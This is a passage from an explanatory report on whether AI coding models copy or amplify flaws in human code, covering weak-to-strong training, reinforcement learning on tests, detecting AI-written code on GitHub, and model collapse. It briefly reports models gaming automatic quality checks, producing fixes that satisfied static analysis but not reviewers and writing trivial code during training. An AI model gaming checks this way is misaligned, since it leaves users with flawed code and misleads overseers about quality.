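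The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the ceiling argument on different grounds. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he points out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, anyone can write a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors, by choosing the primes and multiplying them. A model that predicts the factors from the product has to factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, predicting which mistake a person will make may require knowing more than that person does. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays someone well enough to reproduce their mistakes without being equally prone to them.

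This argument is a good reply to the claim that a model cannot learn abilities its demonstrators lack, but it does much less to show that the model's code will be more reliable. Just as the actress still makes the mistakes on stage, a model that imitates human errors still puts them in the code it gives the user.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post also objected to the reasoning, arguing that what training would reward in a perfect predictor is weak evidence of what a model of limited size will learn. The easiest way to predict a common mistake may be to repeat the process that led to it, as in the iterator example. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the post only to answer the claim that imitating human text cannot produce abilities people lack. A later reviewer said the question had become academic by 2024 because developers were already using synthetic data and other kinds of training.

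Researchers can measure the gap between the code a model is able to write and the code it writes by default. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (2026) tested models on hardware designs, which engineers also write as code. In the hardware language Verilog, DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced a working design in 76 percent of cases, but a design that was both working and secure in only 8 percent. Two kinds of prompt about security raised the share of designs that were both working and secure to 41 and 47 percent, but the share that worked fell to about 57 percent.

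A model probably writes safer code when the prompt names the relevant risks. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared prompts that listed weaknesses chosen through a risk analysis with prompts that listed random ones. Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote safe C++ code in 94 percent of cases with the chosen weaknesses and 14 percent with the random ones. For Java, the figures were 96 and 67 percent. The default error rate therefore doesn't show how well a model can do, but to do better the model may need information that an ordinary request leaves out.

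### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested directly whether a model must copy its teacher's errors. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it sometimes labeled wrongly. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60 percent, the student 70 percent and the comparison model 80 percent, the student would have recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the comparison model.

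In almost every setting, the student did better than its teacher. On language tasks, a student from the GPT-4 family typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was comparable to GPT-2. The share recovered ranged from almost none to over 40 percent on chess puzzles, and was usually about 10 percent on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent when the difference in size between student and teacher was largest.

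The students still learned some of their teachers' errors. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, and when the difference in size was large, the students' accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training continued. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, this kind of training should produce perfect imitation and no gain. The students did better partly because training stopped long before that point.

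The experiment may also make the problem look easier than it is for code. The students had not been pretrained to imitate small models, and larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors. But a code model has been trained on a vast amount of human code, so human mistakes should be easy for it to imitate. Burns and colleagues raise this concern about human supervision in general. They also point out that the students' pretraining data probably included similar tasks, in text written by capable people.

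Later work has clarified when a student improves on its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to knowledge that the student already has and the teacher lacks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the teacher's quality limits the student and that too much training on the teacher's labels harms the student. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training on a weak model's labels does not in general recover the correct answers. In one of its experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

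Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show mathematically that a teacher's accuracy does not determine how good the student will be. Their student is a simple linear model, which inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both of two scenarios, but the student's error is 3 when it cannot represent their largest mistakes and 6 when it can. If something similar holds for code models, a simple, regular flaw such as the pasted-in query would be among the easiest to inherit. The theory does not cover the training of large neural networks, so this is only a suggestion.

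### Reinforcement learning on tests

Reinforcement learning replaces the objective on which the ceiling argument depends. Let q be the probability that a model writes the flawed version of a program, and let r_f and r_s be the average grades of the flawed and sound versions. The model's average grade is

J = q · r_f + (1 − q) · r_s

The slope of the average grade with respect to the flaw rate q is r_f − r_s, the flawed version's average grade minus the sound version's. It doesn't depend on the share of programmers who wrote the flaw. If tests sometimes fail the flawed version and always pass the sound one, the average grade is highest at q = 0, so training pushes the flaw rate towards zero whether people made the mistake 30 or 60 percent of the time. The model must occasionally write the sound version, because training can only reinforce code the model produces.

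If both versions always pass, as with the pasted-in query and tests that use only ordinary names, the slope is zero and training does not move the model from the rate it learned from people. The slope can also have the wrong sign. Suppose a secure file server rejects every address that contains two consecutive dots, and a test requests a harmless file called `notes..txt`. The secure server fails and the vulnerable one passes, so training on this test favours the vulnerability.

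Chess provides clear evidence that a model can play far better than humans by learning from results. Zhang and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which used reinforcement learning on games against itself and far surpassed the champion chess programs of its time. Passing a test suite is much less conclusive than winning at chess, where the rules determine the winner.

High scores on coding tests are hard to interpret. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the best system had reached 97 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from GitHub. OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark in February, saying that the problems were increasingly leaking into training data. Programming contests held after a model's training avoid this problem, because the model cannot have memorised the solutions. Kadam found that some methods for improving code quality appeared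 to reduce correctness by up to 9.94 percentage points on an older set of short tasks that models had probably seen. On new contests, none of the methods made a clear difference to correctness.

Kadam also reviewed 628 studies of such methods and found that models often exploit a single automatic measure of quality. Some produced fixes that satisfied a static analysis program but not human reviewers, and some learned to write trivial code during reinforcement learning.

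Without further training, a developer can have the model write several programs and use an external check to choose the best. If each program independently has a 30 percent chance of being flawed, a perfect check on four programs lowers the flaw rate to 0.8 percent. If the check cannot detect the flaw, the rate stays at 30 percent. In Kadam's comparison, this approach did about as well as nearly all of the 66 more elaborate methods, only one of which clearly beat it on its main goal. But for two models, using a static analysis tool to choose among more programs reduced the share that passed hidden tests.

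### Whether newer models write safer code

If developers' tests covered only ordinary use, newer models could become much better at writing working code without that code becoming more secure. *BaxBench* (2025) measures both by having models write the server side of a web application, in 392 combinations of task and software framework, then testing whether each program works and attacking it. In early 2025, even the leading models rarely produced programs that were both correct and secure, and Kadam reports that attacks succeeded against around half of the correct programs.

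Kadam tested thirteen current models in 2026 and found that the more capable ones wrote more secure code. Even so, on SusVibes, a benchmark based on real projects, leading agents wrote working but insecure code in about four in ten tasks.

De Moura and colleagues tested successive models from the same companies on 119 short tasks, with prompts that did not mention security. The gap in the table is the share of all programs that worked but failed a security test. A negative number means the gap shrank.

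| Family | Oldest and newest main model | Change in gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | −5.6 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 |

Google's change could be due to chance, but the gap understates its progress. The share of its programs that worked rose from 69 to 94 percent, so many more working programs could have been insecure. By a rough calculation from these figures, the share of working programs that were vulnerable fell from about 44 to 30 percent. In every family, the newest main model wrote more working, secure code than the oldest.

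The studies that follow model families or compare current models under one procedure show improvement, and they are better evidence of a trend than a widely quoted industry figure that suggests no progress. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) cites that figure from a report by Veracode, a company that sells security testing. In the report, generated code passed security tests 56 percent of the time, and the failure rate had hardly changed over four years of releases. The figure combines more than one hundred models, so it can stay flat while individual families improve.

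Some of that improvement may come from memorisation, because de Moura and colleagues used tasks that are older than most of the models. The study also cannot show which part of training helped. The newer models are safer than their predecessors, but the study has no human scores on the same tasks, so it does not show whether they are safer than the programmers they learned from.

Progress has also been uneven. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a slightly smaller gap than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that caused the most trouble.

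In tasks that involved searching a text, the newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek introduced a new flaw by attempting a more ambitious solution. Older models used a plain search, but these models treated the user's search term as a regular expression, a notation for describing patterns. Some patterns take extremely long to match, so an attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can tie up the server. A test suite that tries only ordinary searches would pass both versions.

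## How generated code returns to public repositories

Two quantities in the earlier formula determine whether the loop makes a flaw more common: the share of AI-written code in the next corpus, and how often that code has the flaw compared with human code. Both are hard to measure because most public code has no label showing whether a person or an AI wrote it. Researchers try to identify AI-written code by its style or by traces that coding tools leave in a project's files and history.

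### Recognising AI-written code by its style

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions. They needed examples of known origin, so they took most of the human ones from 2018, before capable code models existed. They added some from 2022 and 2024 because programming styles change. To create the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. The two functions in each pair did much the same job, so the classifier had to learn differences in how people and models write code.

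The classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.964 on new examples, meaning that, given one AI-written and one human-written function chosen at random, it would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96 percent of the time. Daniotti and colleagues applied it to 31 million functions that GitHub users had published from 2019 to 2024. They estimated that by December 2024, AI wrote 30.1 percent of new or substantially changed Python functions from users in the United States. The estimates for other countries were lower, from 24.3 percent in Germany to 11.7 percent in China.

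The American estimate starts near zero in 2020 and jumps after the releases of GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, which is good evidence that the classifier detects AI use. But the estimate covers only open-source Python code, and an accurate total can still include many mislabeled functions. Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of AI-written functions and 5 percent of human-written ones. If AI wrote 30 percent of all functions, the classifier would flag 30.5 percent, almost exactly the right total. But the flagged functions would be a poor sample for measuring how many flaws AI-written code has, because humans would have written more than a tenth of them.

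Other detectors do much worse. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) applied several to well-known projects. They marked 82 percent of the 2021 code in Go-github and 57 percent in Guava as probably AI-written. Few programmers had AI tools in 2021, so nearly all of these detections must be false alarms. By 2025, when such tools were common, the shares had fallen to 70 and 38 percent. One possible reason for the false alarms is that many detectors treat uniform, predictable code as a sign of AI, and well-kept projects often enforce a uniform style.

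### Traces that coding tools leave

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched for traces of AI tools instead. They used World of Code, the research collection used in the audit of The Stack v2. World of Code now covers more than 180 million repositories. Their first census covered twelve AI tools and used data up to December 2024. The table shows the four kinds of trace they looked for.

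| Trace | Example | Found by December 2024 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | OpenHands commits under its own name | 7,972 commits | Tools that commit under the programmer's name |
| Text in the commit message | "Generated by Replit" | 385,668 commits | Tools that add no text, and messages that people edit |
| Suffix on the author's name | "(aider)" | 25,215 commits | Programmers who leave out the suffix |
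| Configuration file | A file of instructions for Copilot | 92,276 projects | Which code the tool wrote, if any |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came out in 2025 and first appears in the October 2025 round of the census. A search for its bot account found 28,154 commits. When Khosravani and Mockus also searched commit messages for its signature, the total rose to 850,157, about 30 times as many. Searching for bot accounts alone would have ranked Claude Code fifth among the agents instead of second.

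The larger number is also inexact. It leaves out commits that Claude Code did not sign and includes some false matches. When the researchers checked 80 signature matches from several agents by hand, 75 percent were correct. If the same rate applied to Claude Code's signatures, counting only commits from its bot account would still miss more than 95 percent of its commits.

Counting pull requests instead of commits gives different results. According to Khosravani and Mockus, a separate dataset called AIDev contains 814,522 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent, more than from any other agent, but their own search found only 843 Codex commits. AIDev has just 5,137 pull requests from Claude Code. Codex usually works through pull requests, and projects often combine all the commits in a pull request into one, which removes the agent's signature. Claude Code more often commits directly. Anyone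 who counts only commits or only pull requests will therefore miss nearly all the work of one of these agents.

Configuration files reveal the use of some tools that leave almost no other trace, but a project can contain such a file without using the tool. By April 2026, 21,078 projects had a configuration file for Claude. Of these, 63.6 percent also had at least one commit with Claude's signature. The others may have used Claude without leaving a signature, or may not have used it at all.

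Programmers also mention AI in their comments. For *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) searched Python and JavaScript code for 480 phrases such as "generated by ChatGPT" and found 35,361 comments written between December 2022 and March 2026. A comment can show exactly where a programmer used AI, but only if the programmer chose to mention it. It may also be ambiguous, since "suggested by Copilot" could refer to an idea or to the code. To assemble a sample of 500 genuine comments, the researchers had to discard 173 false matches, including one that credited a programmer named Claude.

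Even a genuine trace of an AI tool doesn't prove that the tool wrote every line. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) examined the history of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. Agents made all the substantive changes in 67 percent of them, people made all the substantive changes in 6 percent, and both made substantive changes in 22 percent. The rest were unclear.

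### How much public code is AI-written

Newer estimates count commits or pull requests with visible traces of AI use. Khosravani and Mockus looked at projects with at least one commit attributed to AI. Excluding activity by ordinary bots, AI-attributed commits made up 1.6 percent of these projects' activity in December 2025 and 6.7 percent in March 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, 17 percent of pull requests in these repositories had traces of AI-written code, compared with none in early 2024.

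These figures are lower than the 30 percent that Daniotti and colleagues estimated for the end of 2024, although AI use has grown since. This is probably mainly because many assistants suggest code while a programmer types and leave no trace in the project's history, though a classifier can still detect such code. The studies also count different things in different projects, so nobody can combine their results into one trend.

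Companies report much higher shares. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites Google's statement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code by October 2024, and a September 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude wrote 70 to 90 percent of the company's code. Most of this code is presumably private, so it would not normally enter another developer's corpus of public repositories.

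AI-written code also makes up a smaller share of a corpus than of new code, because a corpus contains many years of older work. Suppose AI wrote 30 percent of the code published in the past two years, and those two years supply a quarter of the corpus. AI-written code would then make up 7.5 percent of the corpus. That share rises as old code becomes a smaller part of the corpus.

### Flaws in AI-written code

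Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, found 6,699 repositories that had at least 100 stars and at least one commit with a clear AI trace. After further filtering, they analysed about 302,600 commits by five assistants in 6,299 of these repositories. They ran static analysis on each changed file before and after the commit. They counted an issue as new only if it was absent before the commit and was on a line the commit changed. They then checked whether each new issue was still in the latest version of the project.

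About 9 percent of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Most were minor. Code smells, such as unused variables, made up 89.3 percent, while 6 percent were errors that could make a program fail and 4.7 percent were security issues. In a manual check of 99 issues, about 86 percent were real.

Two types of flaw described earlier in this report appear here too. In a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote code that pasted a user-supplied table name directly into an SQL query. The maintainer removed the flaw several weeks later. The most common security issue, accounting for 8,677 of the 22,687 cases, was joining file paths in a way that can allow path traversal, the same weakness as in the Node.js file server. As with other static analysis results, probably far fewer of these cases are exploitable.

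Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7 percent were still in the latest version. The share was 22.8 percent for issues more than nine months old and 21.3 percent for those less than three months old. This suggests that programmers remove most issues soon after they appear and leave many of the rest alone, though the older and newer issues come from different commits and may differ in other ways. The tracking also misclassified about 15 percent of the issues that were checked manually.

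An issue can enter a training corpus even if someone fixes it later. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, the agent Devin used a variable that did not exist, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix the error. A developer who copied the repository during that period would have collected the faulty version. The share of issues that remain in the latest version therefore understates the share that could have entered a corpus.

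The AI commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. New code usually brings some new flaws whoever writes it, and Liu and colleagues did not measure human commits, so these figures don't show whether AI makes projects less secure than human programmers would. The researchers considered a human comparison unreliable because programmers often use AI without leaving a trace.

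In an older scan, *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub for comments with phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and ran static analysis on 7,703 files. They assumed the AI-written part of each file began at the comment. About 12 percent of the AI-written code had at least one recognised weakness. The rate was 16 to 18.5 percent for Python and about 9 percent for JavaScript.

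These results are weak evidence about current models. Schreiber and Tippe collected the files in February 2024, and more than 90 percent of them were credited to ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues found security issues in only 1.7 percent of commits, but this is not evidence of improvement, because a commit may change only a few lines of a file and the two studies used different analysis programs.

### Tracing vulnerabilities to AI tools

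A team at Georgia Tech's SSLab starts from publicly reported vulnerabilities instead. For each one, the team finds the commit that fixed it, then searches the project's history for the commit that introduced the vulnerability. If that commit has an AI tool's signature, AI agents examine the code and its history to decide whether the AI-written part contributed to the flaw. The team publishes its results on a website called *Vibe Security Radar*, named after "vibe coding", in which people have AI write software and barely check the code.

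Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the team linked 6 new CVEs to AI-written code in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The total since May 2025 was 74 when the article was written, and the project's website later listed 78. Claude Code appears most often. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, attributes this mainly to Claude Code always leaving a signature, whereas Copilot's autocomplete suggestions leave none.

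Identifying generated code by its signatures can make a tool that signs few of its commits look far safer than one that signs them all. Suppose one tool writes a million commits and signs them all, while another writes two million and signs 5 percent. If both cause 20 vulnerabilities per million commits, the first causes 20 and the second 40. A search for signatures would find all 20 from the first tool but only about 2 from the second.

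People can also remove signatures. The AI assistant OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories, and Zhao says its programmers relied heavily on AI. They removed most of the traces, however, so his team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 cases. Partly for this reason, he estimates that the true number of AI-linked vulnerabilities in open-source software is five to ten times the number found. The estimate is rough because OpenClaw may not be typical. The method also needs a known fix, and the website lists one for only 24 percent of the 46,831 advisories scanned.

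Growth in the amount of AI-written code could explain much of the rise from 6 to 35, so the rise does not show that this code became less secure. If the amount of signed code quadruples and its quality stays the same, the number of traceable vulnerabilities should also roughly quadruple. In the projects that Khosravani and Mockus followed, the share of AI-attributed commits grew about fourfold between December 2025 and March 2026. The comparison is loose because a vulnerability can become public long after the commit that caused it.

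The remaining vulnerabilities cannot serve as a human comparison group. Zhao explained in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that his team could not detect AI involvement in them, which does not mean that people wrote the code. Calculating a vulnerability rate for AI-written code would require the total amount of such code, including code without an AI signature. A fair comparison would also require the total amount of human-written code.

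### Comparisons with human code

Several other studies do compare AI-written and human code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) matched code that was probably AI-written with similar human code. The two had much the same structure, but the AI-written code had more comments. The security differences varied by programming language, so the study doesn't establish which is safer overall.

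Unlabelled AI code makes it harder to compare flaw rates in AI and human code. Suppose a flaw occurs in 20 percent of AI-written functions and 10 percent of human ones. If AI wrote 30 percent of the functions labelled human, that group's flaw rate would be 13 percent, and the difference would appear to be 7 percentage points instead of 10. A study that finds no difference is therefore weaker evidence of equal flaw rates than it seems.

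Khosravani and Mockus measured how often programmers reverted, or undid, commits by three agents and by people in the same projects. Comparing within projects removes some other differences, such as how strict the reviewers are.

| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | Human commits reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

Programmers reverted commits by Claude Code and Aider less often than human commits, but the agents did different work from the humans. About 55 percent of Claude Code's commits mentioned a bug fix, compared with 42 percent of human commits, and a small repair may be less likely to cause problems than a new feature.

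Khosravani and Mockus also checked which commit had last changed a file before a person fixed a bug in it. For all three agents, that commit came from the AI less often than the agent's share of commits would predict, which counts against the idea that AI commits cause more bugs. But they call this their weakest evidence on quality, because their data was missing 15 to 46 percent of the later commits.

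Rahman and colleagues took 1,470 agent and 1,332 human pull requests that 215 projects had accepted, and recorded when someone first changed or deleted each added line. Programmers changed agent lines at 83 percent of the rate for human lines when every pull request had equal weight, but there was no clear difference when every line had equal weight. Neither result suggests that agent code needed more repair, since programmers should then have changed it sooner.

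The reasons for the changes were also similar. Bug fixes made up 35.6 percent of the commits that changed agent code and 32.5 percent of those that changed human code. But an unchanged line may contain a flaw that nobody has noticed, like the one that went undetected for years in the Node.js file server.

The largest before-and-after comparison, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), uses private code. It followed 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double its output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

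This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since AI wrote most of the new code and the company did not have to undo a larger share of it. The evidence on subtler flaws is weaker. Developers' output of bug fixes rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for their output overall, but He, Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

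The share of pull requests with any human review also fell, from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. If reviewers look less closely, they may find fewer flaws, and then fewer people will ask to undo a change. Automated reviewers covered 84 percent of pull requests by the end and may have caught some of what people missed.

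*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found a similar decline in the public projects of AI organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 64 percent fewer comments per line on AI-assisted pull requests than on pull requests in early 2024. For pull requests without an AI trace, the decline was 54 percent.

Together, these comparisons make it unlikely that AI-written code in active projects causes many more of the problems that programmers quickly notice. They provide much less evidence about flaws like the pasted-in query, which works for ordinary input and gives nobody a reason to undo the change. To find out whether AI-written code has more such flaws, researchers would need to run the same security tests on human-written and AI-written code for similar tasks, with a reliable record of who wrote each piece.

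### From a repository to a training corpus

Model developers choose which repositories and file types to collect, then remove duplicates and filter the rest. Each step can change the shares of AI-written code and flawed code in the training corpus, so even a reliable count of flawed AI-written code on GitHub would not show how much of it enters the corpus.

Filtering a training corpus by popularity could exclude most repositories with AI-written code. Liu and colleagues began with 587,118 repositories that seemed to contain AI-written commits, but only 12,770 of them, about 2 percent, had 100 stars or more. Without such a filter, a corpus could include hundreds of thousands of little-known projects whose AI-written code may have had no review. Liu and colleagues did not examine these projects, so their results do not show how common flaws are in them.

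The collection date also limits how much generated code a corpus can contain, and some developers disclose it. The Qwen Team's code corpus runs to the end of September 2025. Khosravani and Mockus found the first Claude Code commits in March 2025, so that corpus can contain at most about seven months of them. According to OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, the model's web crawl ended in May 2026, so it could include pages with much more AI-written code. The Stack v2 came out in 2024, before most of the agents in the later census existed, although it could contain code from earlier assistants.

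A corpus's date limits what it can contain but doesn't show what the developer kept. Disclosures about filtering are harder to use. For instance, the Qwen Team's checks on its fine-tuning examples do not show how much flawed AI-written code remained in the much larger pretraining corpus. A signature identifying code as AI-written is usually in the commit message or the author's name, so it doesn't help once a developer has copied only the contents of a file.

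With a full list of the files in a newer corpus, researchers could check directly whether it contains flawed AI-written code. They could look up every file in World of Code, count those that came from signed AI commits and test a sample for flaws. The count would miss unsigned AI code, but the tests would show that particular flawed files had passed from an AI tool into training data. None of the studies of AI-written code described here traced flawed files into training data.

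## What happens when models train on code from earlier models

The formula given earlier for the flaw rate of the next corpus can be extended to many rounds of training. The following recurrence is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let h be the flaw rate in human code, e the rate in the current corpus, and s the share of generated code in the next corpus. Let a be the flaw rate in generated code that gets through review, divided by e. The flaw rate in the next corpus is then

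e′ = (1 − s)h + s · a · e

If s · a is less than 1, the rate settles at (1 − s)h / (1 − s · a). In the table, h and e both start at 10 percent, and models generate half of each new corpus.

| a | After one round | After five rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 17.6% | 20% |

When a is 1, the rate stays at 10 percent, so a loop alone does not amplify errors.

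The flaw rate also depends on how much of the corpus is generated code. In the previous section's example, AI wrote 7.5 percent of the corpus. At that share, an a of 1.5 would raise the flaw rate only from 10 to 10.4 percent. If AI wrote 90 percent, an a of just 1.05 would raise it from 10 to 18 percent.

In practice, *a* would change as the corpus changes. The effect of a low sampling temperature, for example, builds up with each round. Suppose a program has only a flawed and a sound version, and each model samples at a temperature of 0.5 and trains only on the previous model's output. A flaw that starts in 30 percent of copies would fall to 0.1 percent after three rounds, but one that starts in 60 percent would rise to 96 percent.

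### Model collapse

Even when a is 1, the share of flawed programs in a corpus can change by chance. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 programs, 300 of them flawed, and writes 1,000 new programs, each with a 30 percent chance of having the flaw. It may write 312 flawed programs instead of 300. If the next model trains only on the 1,000 new programs, it learns a rate of 31.2 percent, and its own output will have that rate on average. After enough rounds, either every program has the flaw or none does. The chance that every program ends up with the flaw is 30 percent, the same as its original share, so the average over many such loops stays at 30 percent.

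*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version of this result. Common patterns drift very slowly. In the example, it would take about 1,200 rounds on average before one version replaced the rest. Rare patterns can disappear much sooner. If one program in 10,000 contains a certain safety check and a model writes 10,000 programs, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them has the check. A model trained only on those programs would then have no example of it.

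Shumailov and colleagues call the wider process model collapse. Generated data pollutes the next model's training data, and later models represent the original data less and less accurately. In early collapse, models lose information about rare cases. In late collapse, their output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied. Random sampling error is the main cause, but a model may also be too simple to represent the data, or the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. These errors can build up from one model to the next.

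To test this on language, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for each 64-token passage, and the next model trained on those continuations. Later models were worse at predicting real articles. Given a passage about medieval churches, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

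Rare patterns in code include unusual bugs as well as unusual safety checks, so losing them through model collapse could lower or raise the flaw rate. The spread of a common flaw, such as the pasted-in query, is a different problem because model collapse would not remove such a common pattern.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

Old text usually stays online when new text appears. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping old text in the training data prevents collapse. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories, and each model wrote a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the new stories replaced the old ones in the training data. In the other, the researchers added them to all the earlier stories, including the originals.

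Each generation predicted the original stories less well when new data replaced the old, but when the data accumulated, later models did as well as the first model or better. The size of the dataset did not fully explain the difference, because the models still got worse, although more slowly, when increasingly large sets of generated stories replaced the old ones.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analyse a sequence of linear regressions, each fitted to data generated by earlier ones. Let d be the number of input variables, T the number of data points that each round adds, and σ² the variance of the random noise. After n rounds, the expected test error is

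- with replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n
- with accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times its first-round value if new data replaces the old, but only 1.55 times if the data accumulates. Accumulation limits the error because data from round i makes up only 1/i of the collection when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error.

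This bound covers random errors, which partly cancel out as batches accumulate, but not a flaw that every model writes too often. Suppose the first batch is human code with a flaw rate of 10 percent, and each model adds an equally large batch with a rate 1.5 times that of the collection so far. After five generated batches, the collection's flaw rate is about 20 percent. If each batch replaced the previous one, it would be about 76 percent. Keeping the old code greatly slows the increase, but without new human code or better review the rate continues to rise.

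Accumulation worked better for some kinds of models than for others. In an experiment with images of faces, the error still rose, though slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that another team, using a different kind of image model and a much smaller dataset, found that results deteriorated rapidly even with accumulation.

Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as collapse. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment they discuss, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser's team disagreed because it had stopped growing. Schaeffer, who also worked on Gerstgrasser's paper, and his colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic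 predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially the deletion of all earlier data, but they consider the loss of rare cases a real threat.

Researchers still don't agree on a definition of model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that they should judge individual training sequences rather than the average over many, because a developer can afford only one. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) points to earlier findings that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse, so scale may not solve the problem.

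*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output. In its mathematical setting, a model can avoid collapse even if it trains only on generated data, as long as the model producing that data learns from stable sources. Unstable sources cause collapse, either directly or through other models.

The two sides agree more than their wording suggests. Shumailov's team saw little damage when it kept some original data, and Gerstgrasser's team saw steady damage when it kept none. It remains unclear how much original data a real corpus needs and which rare patterns it would lose first. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that none of the studies it reviews offers a way to tell whether an unlabelled corpus is at risk.

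### Ten generations of Python

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) repeated Shumailov's experiment with code. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 50,000 Python samples. The model then continued each sample for up to 2,048 tokens, and its output became the training data for the next model. The researchers repeated this for ten generations and kept no data from earlier rounds.

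The average perplexity of the generated code, measured with the first fine-tuned model, increased over the generations, and so did its spread. Higher perplexity means that this model assigned the code a lower probability, so later generations' code was less like what the first model would have written.

Evertz and colleagues suggest that such degradation could introduce subtle bugs, but perplexity does not measure bugs. It can be high for a correct but unusual program and low for a common flaw such as the pasted-in query. They did not report whether the programs ran or passed tests, and they describe their case studies as illustrative. The experiment shows that a small code model drifts when it trains only on its predecessor's output, but not whether any particular flaw becomes more common.

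### Five rounds with different kinds of review

Programmers and automatic checks reject some generated code before it reaches a repository. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, compared training without review, with external checks, and with the model reviewing its own output. They describe review as a change in the probabilities of different programs. If the model writes program c for task x with probability p(c | x), and the reviewer accepts it with probability r(x, c), the probability of c among the accepted programs is

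q(c | x) = p(c | x) · r(x, c) / Z(x)

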